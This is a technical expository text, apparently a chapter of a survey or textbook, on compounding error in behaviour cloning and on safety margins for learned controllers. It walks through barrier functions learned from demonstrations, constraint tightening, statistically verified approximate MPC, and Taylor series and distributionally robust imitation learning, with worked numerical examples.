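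Under a distance definition of coverage with epsilon = 0.02, the state p = 0.001, q = 0 counts as covered because it is very close to a recorded state. A clone with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes almost the same action there as at zero. But whether the deviation grows depends on how the action changes with p, and the recordings contain no information about that. A state can therefore lie well inside the covered region even though the data don't determine whether the clone is stable. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the usual notions of coverage in reinforcement learning are too weak for continuous control.

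### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to clones that Simchowitz and colleagues call "simple". Such a clone chooses its action from the current state alone. Its average action must be a smooth function of the state, with a bound L on how fast it changes and a bound M on how sharply it bends. Any noise added to this average must have the same distribution in every state. A deterministic smooth policy is the special case without noise.

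Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so the calculation with *a* still applies. Adding the same kind of noise everywhere does not help either. If two runs of the clone receive identical noise, the noise cancels in the difference between them, and that difference grows as before.

For a family of problems built this way, some learning method achieves an error on the expert's states of at most a constant times n^(−s/k). Here n is the number of demonstrations, k is the dimension of the function to be learned, and s describes its smoothness. But for every method that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family leads to an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

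the smaller of 1.05^T × n^(−s/k) and 1/(ML²).

The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 at 100 steps. If s/k is 1/2, halving the error on the expert's states takes four times as many demonstrations. Canceling the growth over 100 extra steps would take about 17,000 times as many.

The second term limits how much the theorem can prove. A clone that bends very sharply can have a large M, and the minimum cost the theorem guarantees is then small however long the task runs. The theorem does not formally apply to networks built from units with sharp corners, such as ReLU, because they are not smooth in the required sense.

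A companion theorem for the same family shows that costs of this order occur with at least a fixed probability, so the failures are not rare accidents. The expert's own cost is always zero. The bound covers behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment, even when the learner knows the cost function. However, it is a worst-case result, and a clone that happens to guess the right system will perform well.

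The proof depends on the dynamics being unknown. An engineer who knew that the clone would control System 1 could avoid the problem by choosing a value of a between −2.25 and −0.25. More generally, if the dynamics are known and the expert is known to stabilise them, a learner can restrict its search to policies that stabilise the system, though Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this search may take too much computation.

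### Policies that escape the bound

A clone can also avoid exponential growth by breaking any one of the three restrictions on simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single-state system whose sign is unknown. With a growth factor of 1.2, the next x is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u. A smooth deterministic policy with u = kx near zero fails in at least one case, because k must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 for the plus sign and between 0.2 and 2.2 for the minus sign.

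A clone with a clock can alternate between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x. One of the two cancels x exactly, so x reaches zero after at most two actions. A clone with a memory can do better. It observes the effect of its first action, works out the sign and then applies the right correction, even if the factor 1.2 is unknown.

Randomness helps if it depends on the state. Suppose the clone tosses a coin at each step to choose between the two responses. With probability one half, x becomes zero and stays there; otherwise its magnitude grows by a factor of 2.4. The average deviation still grows by a fifth per step, but only because of increasingly rare runs with very large deviations. If the cost of each step is at most 1, a starting deviation of 0.001 keeps the expected cost at every step below about 0.004.

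A deterministic clone without a clock or memory can succeed by dividing the line into bands that get thinner towards zero and alternating between the two responses from one band to the next, which makes the policy extremely jagged near zero. In this example, x can grow by a factor of up to 5.76 before it shrinks to zero.

These policies keep the expected cost low, but they can leave a certified region. Under any of them, a wrong first guess can multiply x by 2.4 in a single step. If the certified region ends at 0.1 and x is 0.05, the next state may be 0.12. An engineer who needs forward invariance would have to keep the clone far enough inside the region that such a jump could not take it out.

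State-dependent randomness also has limits. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, given enough demonstrations, the error either still grows exponentially or falls more slowly with additional data than the error on the expert's states. They use an error measure that gives more weight to rare runs with large errors.

### Behaviour cloning, diffusion and chunking in simulation

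Two popular techniques in robot learning break the restrictions, though neither was designed to. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so the spread of its actions can differ from state to state. With *action chunking*, the clone predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the states in between. The action at a given moment then depends on an earlier state and on the action's position within the chunk.

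Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a four-dimensional version of System 1, with slightly weaker instability to make the effect of longer runs visible. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and evaluated it from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps. The expert keeps p at zero, and the score was p's largest deviation from zero so far in the run.

Ordinary behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss had strong compounding error. The diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further, with no exponential growth in error. As the ordinary clone trained, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its deviation in runs rose, so using the held-out loss to decide when to stop training would have meant keeping a worse policy.

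Random actions that ignored the state did better over time than every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but each one faded because the system was stable. Doing nothing had the same advantage. Neither is a useful controller, since the score measured only how far the system strayed in one direction. The comparison confirms that the clone's feedback caused the damage, not the system itself.

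The test used a single system designed to be difficult, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary robots. Open-loop stability, however, is common in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robot policies only command a position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller then moves the arm there. The arm and its controller together are approximately stable without feedback from the policy. Chunking helps in such systems because their stability shrinks earlier errors while the clone carries out a chunk without feedback.

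### Systems that are unstable without control

When the system is unstable without control, chunking loses this advantage. In the one-dimensional example, a deviation roughly doubles over a chunk of four actions, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a separate, stronger result for such systems, even when the expert stabilises them and both the expert and the dynamics are smooth. For any learning method, there is at least one problem in the family where the clone does worse than the expert by at least a constant times the smaller of 2^T × n^(−s/k) and 1. This holds even if the clone is jagged, random or dependent on the entire history, so none of the earlier workarounds helps. The factor 2^T exceeds a million after 20 steps, so even an error of one in a million on the expert's states gives little protection.

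The theorem requires a state with many dimensions. The horizon can be at most half of e^(d/8), where d is the number of dimensions, so a task of 100 steps needs at least 43. A humanoid robot with about twenty joints has about 40, since each joint has a position and a velocity. The one-dimensional example is far too small because its unknown sign leaves only two candidate systems, and a clone can test one of them in a single step. With many dimensions, there may be too many candidates to test before the error has grown large.

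Zhang and colleagues conclude that no change to the algorithm alone can remove this exponential growth if the distribution of demonstrations stays the same. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with different data, even plain behaviour cloning avoids it, provided the expert stabilises the system and the recorded states are spread out enough.

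## Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

If the dynamics are known, a safety filter with a valid barrier function can correct a cloned policy's actions. Robey and colleagues learn such a function from demonstrations and prove conditions under which it is valid. They use each recorded action as evidence that at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition near the state where the expert took it, not as an action for the filter to copy.

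Training a function to separate safe states from unsafe ones is not enough, as the failure of h(x) = 1.5 − |x| showed. Robey and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, because nothing in its training ensures that any action can keep the system inside the learned set. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, describes the 2020 conditions as the first to ensure that a barrier function learned in this way is correct.

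### The demonstrated region and the layer around it

The construction uses three sets.

- **D**, the demonstrated region, is the union of balls of radius epsilon around the demonstrated states, without its outer edge. Epsilon must be small enough for D to lie inside the safe set.
- **N** is a layer of chosen width around D, including the edge of D itself. The training procedure labels every state in N as unsafe.
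- **C**, the certified region, contains the states in D or N where the learned function h is at least zero.

Suppose the recordings of the one-dimensional system contain eleven states, spaced 0.02 apart from −0.1 to 0.1. With epsilon = 0.01, D runs from −0.11 to 0.11. If the layer is 0.02 wide, N runs from −0.13 to −0.11 and from 0.11 to 0.13.

The layer is an example of padding. It is there to make h change sign before the edge of the data. Its label is false here, since the expert could recover from any state in N. The samples in N need no actions, so a computer can generate them on a grid without anyone driving the system to those states.

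Nothing constrains h beyond N, so it may become positive again a little further out. The definition of C therefore includes only states in D or N. In continuous time, the positive values beyond N are harmless because a system that starts in C would have to cross N, where h is negative, to reach them.

### Three constraints

Training looks for a smooth function h that meets three constraints at the sampled states.

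| Constraint | Where it applies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Demonstrated states | h ≥ γ_safe |
| Negativity | Samples in N | h ≤ −γ_unsafe |
| Derivative | Demonstrated state-action pairs | rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ γ_dyn |

The rate of change in the last row is how fast h changes when the expert's action is applied in the recorded state. Computing it requires the system's dynamics. The three γ values are positive numbers called *slacks*. If they were zero, a function could satisfy the conditions at every sample but violate them between samples.

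### Why h is negative on the whole layer

Let the samples in N form an epsilon-net with spacing ε̄, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for h around those samples. Robey and colleagues prove that if h ≤ −γ_unsafe at every sample and ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L, then h is negative on all of N.

To see why, take any state x in N. Some sample xᵢ lies within ε̄ of it, and h can change by at most Lε̄ between the two. Therefore

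h(x) ≤ h(xᵢ) + Lε̄ ≤ −γ_unsafe + Lε̄ < 0.

It follows that C contains no part of N, so C lies inside D, and D lies inside the safe set.

The proof also works with a separate local Lipschitz constant for each sample. A sample can then cover a wide neighbourhood where h is nearly flat, but a larger slack or closer samples are needed where h is steep.

### The same argument for the dynamics

The derivative constraint has to hold throughout D, not only at the recorded states. For a recorded pair (xᵢ, uᵢ), define

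q(x) = rate of change of h at x under the action uᵢ + α(h(x)).

The state x varies in this definition while the action stays fixed. Let L_q be a Lipschitz constant for q. Every state x in D lies within epsilon of some recorded xᵢ, and so

q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − L_q × epsilon ≥ γ_dyn − L_q × epsilon.

If epsilon ≤ γ_dyn/L_q, this is non-negative, so the expert's action at xᵢ satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the ball around xᵢ. The action is also within the permitted limits, because the expert used it.

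The proof needs only one suitable action at each state, and the filter may choose a different one, so the proof holds even if the policy imitates the demonstrator poorly. However, L_q is harder to bound than L because it depends on how quickly the dynamics and the slope of h change from state to state.

Using the expert's action can make the method unnecessarily cautious. In *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out that for some simple action limits, a formula gives the action that raises h fastest, so the constraint no longer depends on the recorded action. They still value demonstrations as a sign that a safe action exists. But with known dynamics and such a formula, an engineer could also test states that no expert visited, which could extend the certified region to 1.0 in the one-dimensional system. The edge of the demonstrations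 therefore limits the method partly because its evidence comes from recorded actions.

### Why positivity and negativity conflict

For the one-dimensional system, the candidate h(x) = c − |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. One sample at 0.12 covers the positive half of N with a spacing of 0.01. The proof for the layer requires γ_unsafe to be above 0.01, so h(0.12) must be below −0.01 and c must be below 0.11. The same reasoning shows that h is non-negative on all of D only if γ_safe is at least 0.01. At the outermost demonstrated state, 0.1, this requires c to be at least 0.11, so no value of c satisfies both conditions.

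A more flexible function would not help. The state 0.11 lies within epsilon of a demonstrated state, so proving that h is positive around the demonstrated state would require h to be non-negative at 0.11. But 0.11 also belongs to N, where h must be negative.

Robey and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of slope. Some pair of safe and unsafe samples is at most about ε + ε̄ apart, and h must fall by γ_safe + γ_unsafe between them. If the slacks are large, the required slope can exceed γ_unsafe/ε̄, the limit that the proof for N imposes.

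### The buffer

Their solution is to drop the positivity constraint at demonstrated states near N. It remains only at states whose distance from every sample in N is at least

(γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L.

This distance lets h fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe without its slope exceeding L. The construction therefore uses both kinds of margin. Padding assigns a false label to states outside the demonstrated region, and shrinking excludes some states inside it from the claimed safe set.

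In the one-dimensional system with γ_safe = 0.02, γ_unsafe = 0.04 and L = 1, the buffer extends 0.06 inward from the sample at 0.12, so the positivity condition applies only to demonstrated states between −0.06 and 0.06. The function h(x) = 0.08 − |x| meets both margins exactly, with h(0.06) = 0.02 and h(0.12) = −0.04. The certified region runs from −0.08 to 0.08.

The function may take either sign at the demonstrated states in the buffer, which are not treated as unsafe samples. The derivative constraint still applies to these states. This matters because the recordings from the buffer show how to get back into C.

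The buffer cannot be arbitrarily thin. For the proof to cover the states between the samples, γ_safe must be at least Lε and γ_unsafe must exceed Lε̄, so the buffer is always wider than ε + ε̄. Rescaling h doesn't change the width, because multiplying h by ten also multiplies L, γ_safe and γ_unsafe by ten. To get a thinner buffer, the engineer needs denser samples.

### The theorem

Let D̄ be the union of epsilon-balls around the demonstrated states that keep their positivity constraint. Robey and colleagues prove that if h satisfies the relaxed constraints and the samples are dense enough for the slacks, then

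D̄ ⊆ C ⊂ D ⊆ safe set,

and h is a valid barrier function on D. A filter based on h then makes C forward invariant, as long as the filtered action varies smoothly enough with the state. The set D̄ gives a minimum size for C. In the one-dimensional example it extends to 0.07 on each side, slightly less than C itself.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The engineer knows the dynamics exactly, and the action enters them linearly.
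- The engineer knows the safe set well enough to check that D lies inside it.
- The samples are dense: epsilon is at most γ_safe/L and γ_dyn/L_q, and ε̄ is below γ_unsafe/L.
- The Lipschitz constants of h and q have known upper bounds.

The demonstrated states always form an epsilon-net of D, because D consists of the balls of radius epsilon around them. An engineer can therefore formally satisfy the density condition by choosing a very small epsilon. But if the recordings are sparse, D then breaks into separate balls, each with its own layer and buffer, and there may be no certified region left.

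The expert doesn't have to be optimal. A poor action can violate the derivative constraint at that sample, but the violation is detected during training because the constraint is computed from the known dynamics. So under these assumptions, bad demonstrations lead to no certificate rather than a false one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable h exists. If the search finds none, the samples may be too far apart, the chosen family of functions may be too limited, or the recordings may contain too few recoveries, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

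Robey and colleagues search for the function with the smallest norm that meets the constraints, which favours smooth functions. If h is a weighted sum of fixed functions and α is linear, the problem without the Lipschitz bounds is convex, and standard software can solve it efficiently. For a neural network, they replace the constraints with penalties and minimise the total, so the trained network can violate a constraint at some samples in exchange for a better fit elsewhere. In both cases the engineer has to estimate the Lipschitz constants afterwards, check the conditions at every sample, and change the slacks and retrain if any check fails.

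### A worked example in the plane

Robey and colleagues check all the conditions on a system with two coordinates. The first coordinate obeys

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁,

and the second follows the same rule with x₂ and u₂. A state is safe if neither coordinate exceeds 1.

In this experiment, the expert circles the origin at radii of 0.2666, 0.3 and 0.3333, with 80 points sampled on each circle. Additional runs move inward from radius 0.4666 to 0.3666 or outward from 0.1333 to 0.2333. The unsafe samples lie on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. The learned barrier function h is a weighted sum of 200 random cosine waves, and α(h) = h.

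The paper gives the slacks and spacings, from which the largest permitted slopes follow by division.

| Constraint | Slack | Spacing | Largest slope (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | 0.1 | 0.01666 | about 6, for h |
| Negativity | 0.3 | 0.0333 | about 9, for h |
| Derivative | 0.01 | 0.01666 | about 0.6, for q |

These limits apply where a constraint holds with equality. If q is 0.1 at a sample instead of 0.01, its slope there may be as high as 6.

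Positivity applies only on the three circles. Between the outermost circle and the unsafe samples at radius 0.5, h has to fall from 0.1 to −0.3 over a distance of 0.1667, which requires an average slope of about 2.4, well within the limits. The inner gap has the same width and requires the same slope. Without the buffer, positivity would also apply at radius 0.4666, only 0.0334 from the unsafe samples. The slope required there would be about 12, which exceeds the limits for both positivity and negativity.

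By the same arithmetic, a slope of 6 would need a gap of only 0.067, so the buffer is about 2.5 times as wide as these two constraints require. The derivative constraint may explain the difference, since a steeper h generally makes q change faster.

The derivative constraint also shows why the expert has to demonstrate recoveries. On the circles, h is at least 0.1, so an expert who moves along a line of constant h keeps q at or above 0.1 and easily meets the constraint. At radius 0.4666, the learned h is near −0.2, based on a straight line between zero at about 0.4 and at most −0.3 at 0.5. To meet the constraint there, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.21. At a slope of 3, this requires the expert to move inward at a speed of about 0.07, so circling at that radius would violate the constraint.

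### How much of the demonstrated region remains

Robey and colleagues report that C is a ring with radii of about 0.2333 and 0.4, and D is a ring with radii of about 0.1333 and 0.4666. By these figures, C is half as wide as D and has about 53% of its area. In advance, the theorem guarantees only D̄, roughly the ring from 0.25 to 0.35, which has 30% of D's area. The learned function therefore certifies a considerably larger region.

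The reported radii of D are where the recovery runs start. The formal definition adds another epsilon on each side, and C then keeps about 48%.

The paper checks the conditions at every sample, using the slope of h or q there to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. It states that the samples form a net with epsilon = 0.01666, but the stated layout seems slightly too coarse for that. Neighbouring points on a circle are about 0.024 apart and the circles are 0.033 apart, so a state in the middle of four points is about 0.021 from the nearest one. Checks at the samples would not reveal these gaps, but a few more points on each circle, or more circles between them, would close them.

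The example is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence that the method is needed, because the expert's controller already used a hand-written barrier function, the smaller of 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂. That function certifies the entire safe set, while the learned one certifies a small ring inside it.

### Starting outside the certified region

Some of the test runs start outside C. The theorem partly covers those that start in D, where the barrier condition also holds, so h must rise while it is negative. With α(h) = h, for example, h rises from −0.2 to at least −0.01 within three units of time. The system therefore approaches C as long as it stays in D.

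Runs that started well outside D also converged to C. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since the condition has not been shown to hold that far out and no demonstration constrains h there. Robey and colleagues call the result perhaps surprising and suggest that the smoothness conditions imposed in training allow h to generalise beyond the expert's behaviour.

The system makes such convergence easier because the factor x₁² + 1 is never zero and Robey and colleagues give no limit on the action in this example. The controller can therefore produce any velocity and satisfy the barrier condition wherever h has a nonzero slope. A system with tight action limits, like the one-dimensional example, lacks this advantage.

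### Safe states inside the ring

The false labels in the middle of the ring arise because N surrounds D on every side. These labels shrink C, so a filter that relies on h will steer the system away from harmless states.

Robey and colleagues formalize their reply with a set F of safe states outside C from which the system can fail only by first passing through C. No barrier condition covers the system in F, but once it returns to C, the filter can keep it there. In the planar example, the engineer could leave out the unsafe samples at radius 0.1. If C then extended inward to the inner edge of D and kept its outer border, it would cover about 71% of D instead of 53%.

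The argument requires C to enclose F completely. If one sector of the ring had no demonstrations, the system could escape through it. Complete enclosure also becomes rarer with more dimensions. For example, similar trajectories through three-dimensional space form a tube, whose open ends leave gaps in the boundary. Knowledge of the particular system can fill such gaps. In a simulation of two aircraft, Robey and colleagues use the fact that aircraft that are far apart would have to come closer before they could collide.

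### Systems that jump

A *hybrid* system moves continuously at some times and jumps at others. A walking robot is one example, because its joint velocities change almost instantly when its foot strikes the ground. Lindemann and colleagues extend the method to hybrid systems by adding a constraint for the jumps. Immediately after a jump under the recorded action, h must be at least as large as a fourth slack. The derivative constraint between jumps is unchanged.

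The one-dimensional system consists entirely of jumps, so only the new jump constraint applies to its dynamics. The expert's action at x = 0.1 leads to 0.05, where h(x) = 0.08 − |x| equals 0.03. The dynamics multiply differences between states by 1.2, so the same action takes any state within 0.01 of 0.1 to within 0.012 of 0.05, where h is at least 0.018. Every other demonstrated state lands closer to zero, so the jump constraint holds throughout D.

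A jump can skip over the layer N, which continuous motion would have to cross. For example, a push of 0.2 from x = 0.08 leads to 0.296, beyond the layer's end at 0.13. If h is positive there, a filter that only checks the sign of h after the jump would allow the push. The engineer can prevent this by making the filter also check that the next state lies in D, or by widening N to cover the longest possible jump.

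Lindemann and colleagues test the extension on a bouncing ball whose speed must not exceed 2. The controller can adjust the air resistance and how much speed the ball keeps when it hits the floor. In a 2.25-second simulation, a filter with the learned function kept the ball in the certified region, even though the controller it corrected was set to follow a path that broke the speed limit. The learned function was slightly more conservative than one written by hand.

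They also checked the conditions of the proof at the sampled states. The negativity condition held at every sample, the positivity condition at 98.81% of them, and the derivative and jump conditions at 98.74%, but the theorem requires every condition to hold at all of its samples. Where a check fails, the proof doesn't cover the area near that sample, though the system may still be safe there. Some failures are expected if positivity applies to every demonstrated state, for the same reason as at x = 0.11. Lindemann and colleagues recommend the buffer for such cases and note that it shrinks the certified region.

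Their second test is a simulated two-legged walker on a slope. The filter corrects a controller that applies no force, and a run counts as a success if the walker takes at least eight steps. The filtered walker succeeded from a range of starting states similar to that of the expert controller, including some from which the expert failed. The test varied only the swing leg's starting angle and speed, so it covered a two-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional state space. The learned function was generally positive at states marked safe and negative at states marked unsafe, which falls short of what the theorem requires. The result is therefore evidence that the filter works in practice, but it does not certify that the filter is safe.

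All these proofs assume that the engineer's model of the system is exact. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same sets and buffer but tightens the constraints to allow for a bounded error in the model.

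## Margins for errors in the policy, the model and the sensors

The theorem in the previous section assumes an exact model and a safety filter that corrects the policy's actions. In practice, a cloned policy may have to follow a planned path without a filter, and a filter may have to work with an approximate model and imperfect sensors. If engineers know how large each error can be, they can calculate the margin it requires.

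### Constraint tightening

*Constraint tightening* means planning with stricter limits than the real ones, so that the system stays within the real limits even when it deviates from the plan.

Suppose that the one-dimensional system has to follow a planned path z instead of returning to zero. The plan includes an action v for each step, so next z = 1.2z + v. The expert applies u = v − 0.7(x − z), which halves any deviation from the plan:

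next deviation = 1.2(x − z) − 0.7(x − z) = 0.5(x − z).

A clone copies this rule with an imitation error of at most 0.01. Each error shifts the next state by up to 0.01, and its effect then halves at every step. If x starts on the planned path, the total deviation is therefore at most

0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02.

The plan must keep z within 0.08 to keep x within the covered range of 0.1. A margin smaller than 0.02 would not be enough, because x gets arbitrarily close to 0.1 if the plan holds z at 0.08 and the clone always errs outward by 0.01.

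The planned actions need a margin too. The clone may need up to 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 to correct a deviation, and its own error can add another 0.01. The motor's limit is 0.2, so the plan can only use actions up to 0.176.

The margin needed depends on how strongly the expert corrects deviations. If deviations shrank by only a tenth per step, the same error of 0.01 per step could build up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which would leave no room for a plan. If the clone replayed the planned actions without any correction, deviations would grow by a fifth per step and could exceed 0.1 after seven steps. In that case, no fixed margin would be enough for a long path.

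A system that returns to zero can tolerate errors of up to 0.05, as calculated earlier. Allowing plans that stay near the edge requires the stricter limit.

### Why the argument is not circular

The error bound of 0.01 applies only at covered states, because the clone has no training data elsewhere. The system stays in covered states only if the margin works, and the size of the margin comes from the error bound. A proof by induction shows that this reasoning is sound, even though it looks circular.

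At every step, x is covered and lies within 0.02 of z, which can be shown by induction. This holds at the start, where x = z and z is within 0.08. Suppose it holds at some step. Since x is covered, the clone's error is at most 0.01, so the next x differs from the next z by at most 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02. The next z is within 0.08, so the next x is within 0.1 and therefore covered. By induction, the claim holds at every step.

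The proof is not circular because it uses the clone's error only at the current state, which the previous step showed to be covered.

The bound must apply to the largest error anywhere in the covered range. A small average error is not enough, as the earlier clone with a mean squared error of 0.00018 showed. If an engineer can test the clone only at some states, a Lipschitz constant for the error can extend the bound to the states between them.

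### A learned controller with a tested error bound

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) made constraint tightening practical for a learned controller. Their expert was a *model predictive controller*, a program that plans a sequence of actions at every step but applies only the first. Planning can be too slow for fast machines or cheap hardware, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the program's actions.

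The engineer first chooses η, the largest imitation error to allow, and designs the expert to tolerate errors up to that size. The engineer then trains the network and tests whether its error stays below η. The expert therefore leaves room for the network's mistakes, which a human demonstrator can't be relied on to do.

Because the program plans again from the real state at every step, the margin can start at zero and grow along the plan. With the numbers from the running example, the limits are:

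| Steps ahead | Largest deviation | Limit on the planned state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.0175 | 0.0825 |
| Many | Approaches 0.02 | Approaches 0.08 |

These limits ensure that the program can always find another plan. After one step, the real state may be up to 0.01 away from the planned one. The program can keep the rest of the old plan and add the expert's corrections, which shifts the remaining states by at most 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on. Each state is now one step closer to the present, so its limit is looser by the same amount as its maximum shift. The plan must also end in a small region around the target where a simple backup controller is known to work, so that the program can use that controller to extend the old plan by one step.

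Hertneck and colleagues prove that the expert then respects all limits on states and actions, even if its actions are off by up to η. A network whose error never exceeds η has the same guarantee, because its action equals the expert's plus a permitted error.

The method was tested on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller sets the coolant flow between 0 and 2, and η is 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. Deviations shrink by only about 0.4% per step, according to the paper's decay rate, so by the end of the 180-step plan the limits on the state are about 27% tighter than the real ones. An earlier method that based the margin on Lipschitz constants would have required an error below 10⁻⁴¹, which no training procedure could achieve.

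The network learned from about 1.6 million states on a regular grid. Since the expert is a program, it can supply an action for any state from which a plan exists, so the data don't become sparse at the edges the way ordinary demonstrations do.

### Checking the error statistically

Proving that a neural network's error is below η everywhere is hard, so Hertneck and colleagues instead draw random starting states, run the network from each one in simulation and compare its action with the expert's at every state in the run. A run passes only if the error stays at or below η until the system reaches the region around the target.

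The test counts whole runs because the states within one run depend on each other, whereas runs from independently drawn starting states are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how far the observed pass rate can be from the true one. With p runs and a permitted chance δ of a misleading result, the gap is at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

For 34,980 runs and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.0087. About 45 runs failed, so the observed pass rate was 99.87%. Subtracting 0.0087 from that rate leaves about 99%, so with 99% confidence, the network keeps the system stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states.

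This test measures the error in states the network itself reaches, which a held-out set of demonstrations can't do, as the earlier comparison of three clones showed. But the test requires an expert that can be consulted at any state and a simulator that matches the real system. The result also doesn't show which starting states make up the remaining 1%. They could all lie along the edge of the allowed region, where a guarantee may matter most.

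The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer, though running the simulations in parallel would shorten this. The finished network needed 3 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the expert.

### Errors in the model and the sensors

A safety filter needs the current state and a model to predict how the barrier function h will change, but it doesn't need to imitate the expert accurately. In their 2021 paper, Lindemann and colleagues adapt the barrier condition for cases where both the state and the model are uncertain.

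They write the true dynamics as F + Gu, where F is the motion without control and G determines the effect of an action u. The engineer has approximate models of both, with errors of at most Δ_F and Δ_G, and an estimate of the state with an error of at most Δ_X. The filter accepts an action only if

modelled rate of change of h + α(h) − s(Δ_F + Δ_G|u|) − KΔ_X ≥ 0.

Here s is the steepness of h at the estimated state. If the model is wrong by Δ_F, the rate of change of h is wrong by at most sΔ_F. The term with Δ_G grows with the size of the action because a larger action amplifies any error in its predicted effect. K is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the other terms can change between the estimated state and the true one, and it can depend on u.

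The proof deals with state-estimation error first and then model error. An action that passes the test at the estimated state also satisfies the condition without the last term at the true state, because that term covers the largest possible difference between the two states. The model-error term covers the largest possible difference between modelled and true motion, so the ordinary barrier condition holds for the real system.

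For a continuous-time version of the running example, let x change at the rate 0.2x + u, with h = 0.08 − |x| and α(h) = h. At an estimated x of 0.06, h is 0.02 and the model predicts that h changes at the rate −0.012 − u. Each additional source of error requires the controller to push inward more strongly:

| Errors the filter allows for | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| None | u ≤ 0.008 |
| Drift wrong by up to 0.01 | u ≤ −0.002 |
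| Also, effect of the action wrong by up to 10% | u ≤ −0.0022 |
| Also, measured x wrong by up to 0.005 | u ≤ −0.0089 |

In the last row, K is 1.2, so the sensor error reduces the available room by 1.2 × 0.005 = 0.006. Dividing by 0.9 accounts for the possible 10% loss in the action's effect. The expert's action at 0.06 is −0.042, which satisfies every row.

Larger errors may leave no permitted action. If the effect of an action could be wrong by 100%, for example, pushing harder would not help because the guaranteed effect would be zero.

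When the barrier function is learned from demonstrations, sensor errors also make the data cover the states less densely, because the engineer knows the demonstrated states only through the same imperfect estimates. If every state in the region is within 0.01 of an estimate, and each estimate may be off by 0.005, a state can be up to 0.015 from the nearest one actually demonstrated. For the proof to hold over this larger distance, the derivative constraint needs more slack or the demonstrations must be denser.

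The definition assumes that the error bounds hold at every state, which is a strong assumption for a camera-based system because an estimator trained on images from the demonstrations may be much less accurate elsewhere. Lindemann and colleagues note that earlier work uses finite data to derive a bound on the sensor error that holds with high probability, but that work assumes unlimited actions.

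### Taylor series imitation learning

Constraint tightening requires a bound on the imitation error at states near the demonstrations, because the clone never follows them exactly. *Taylor series imitation learning* provides such a bound by training the clone to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives, which describe how the actions change when the state changes slightly.

The weak clone u = −0.15x takes the same action as the expert at x = 0, so ordinary behaviour cloning finds no error there. But the expert's derivative is −0.7 and the clone's is −0.15, so the new method would detect an error of 0.55.

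Suppose that at every recorded state the clone's action is wrong by at most e₀ and its derivative by at most e₁. If L limits how quickly both policies' derivatives change, the imitation error at distance r from a recorded state is at most

e₀ + e₁r + Lr².

With e₀ = 0.002, e₁ = 0.1 and L = 1, the error within 0.02 of a demonstration is at most 0.0044. Suppose the clone starts where the demonstration did. If its deviation is at most 0.02 at one step, its deviation at the next step is at most 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.0044 = 0.0144. This is below 0.02, so the induction from the earlier proof works here too.

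The method requires the expert's derivatives, which ordinary recordings don't contain. An engineer can calculate them if the expert is a program, but a human driver can't report how much their steering would have changed if the car had been ten centimetres further left. Derivatives would also have distinguished the two systems with identical recordings, because their experts respond to p with different slopes, −1.25 and 0.9375.

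### Separating imitation error from model error

Taylor series imitation learning assumes that the model matches the real system. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) combine it with a second controller that compensates for model errors and random disturbances. They bound the average distance between the real system's path and the expert's by splitting it into two parts:

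total gap ≤ gap caused by imitation + gap caused by the model and disturbances.

The first part is the difference between the clone and the expert when both run in the model. The second is the difference between the real system, controlled by the clone and the second controller, and the model, controlled by the clone alone. By the triangle inequality, the total difference is at most the sum of the two parts.

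To bound the first part, Gahlawat and colleagues assume that under the expert's control, any two paths in the model approach each other at a rate of at least λ. If an action of size 1 can change the state at a rate of at most Δ_g, their inequality implies that the deviation is at most

(Δ_g/λ) × largest imitation error along the path.

This is the continuous-time equivalent of 0.01/(1 − 0.5). With n demonstrations, the bound on this part of the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. But it also grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, so reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% could make the margin about ten times larger.

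The second part depends on an adaptive controller that runs the model alongside the real system. It compares the predicted state with the measured one, estimates the disturbance that would explain the difference, smooths the estimate and subtracts it from the action. This controller needs no training data, so its bound doesn't improve with more demonstrations.

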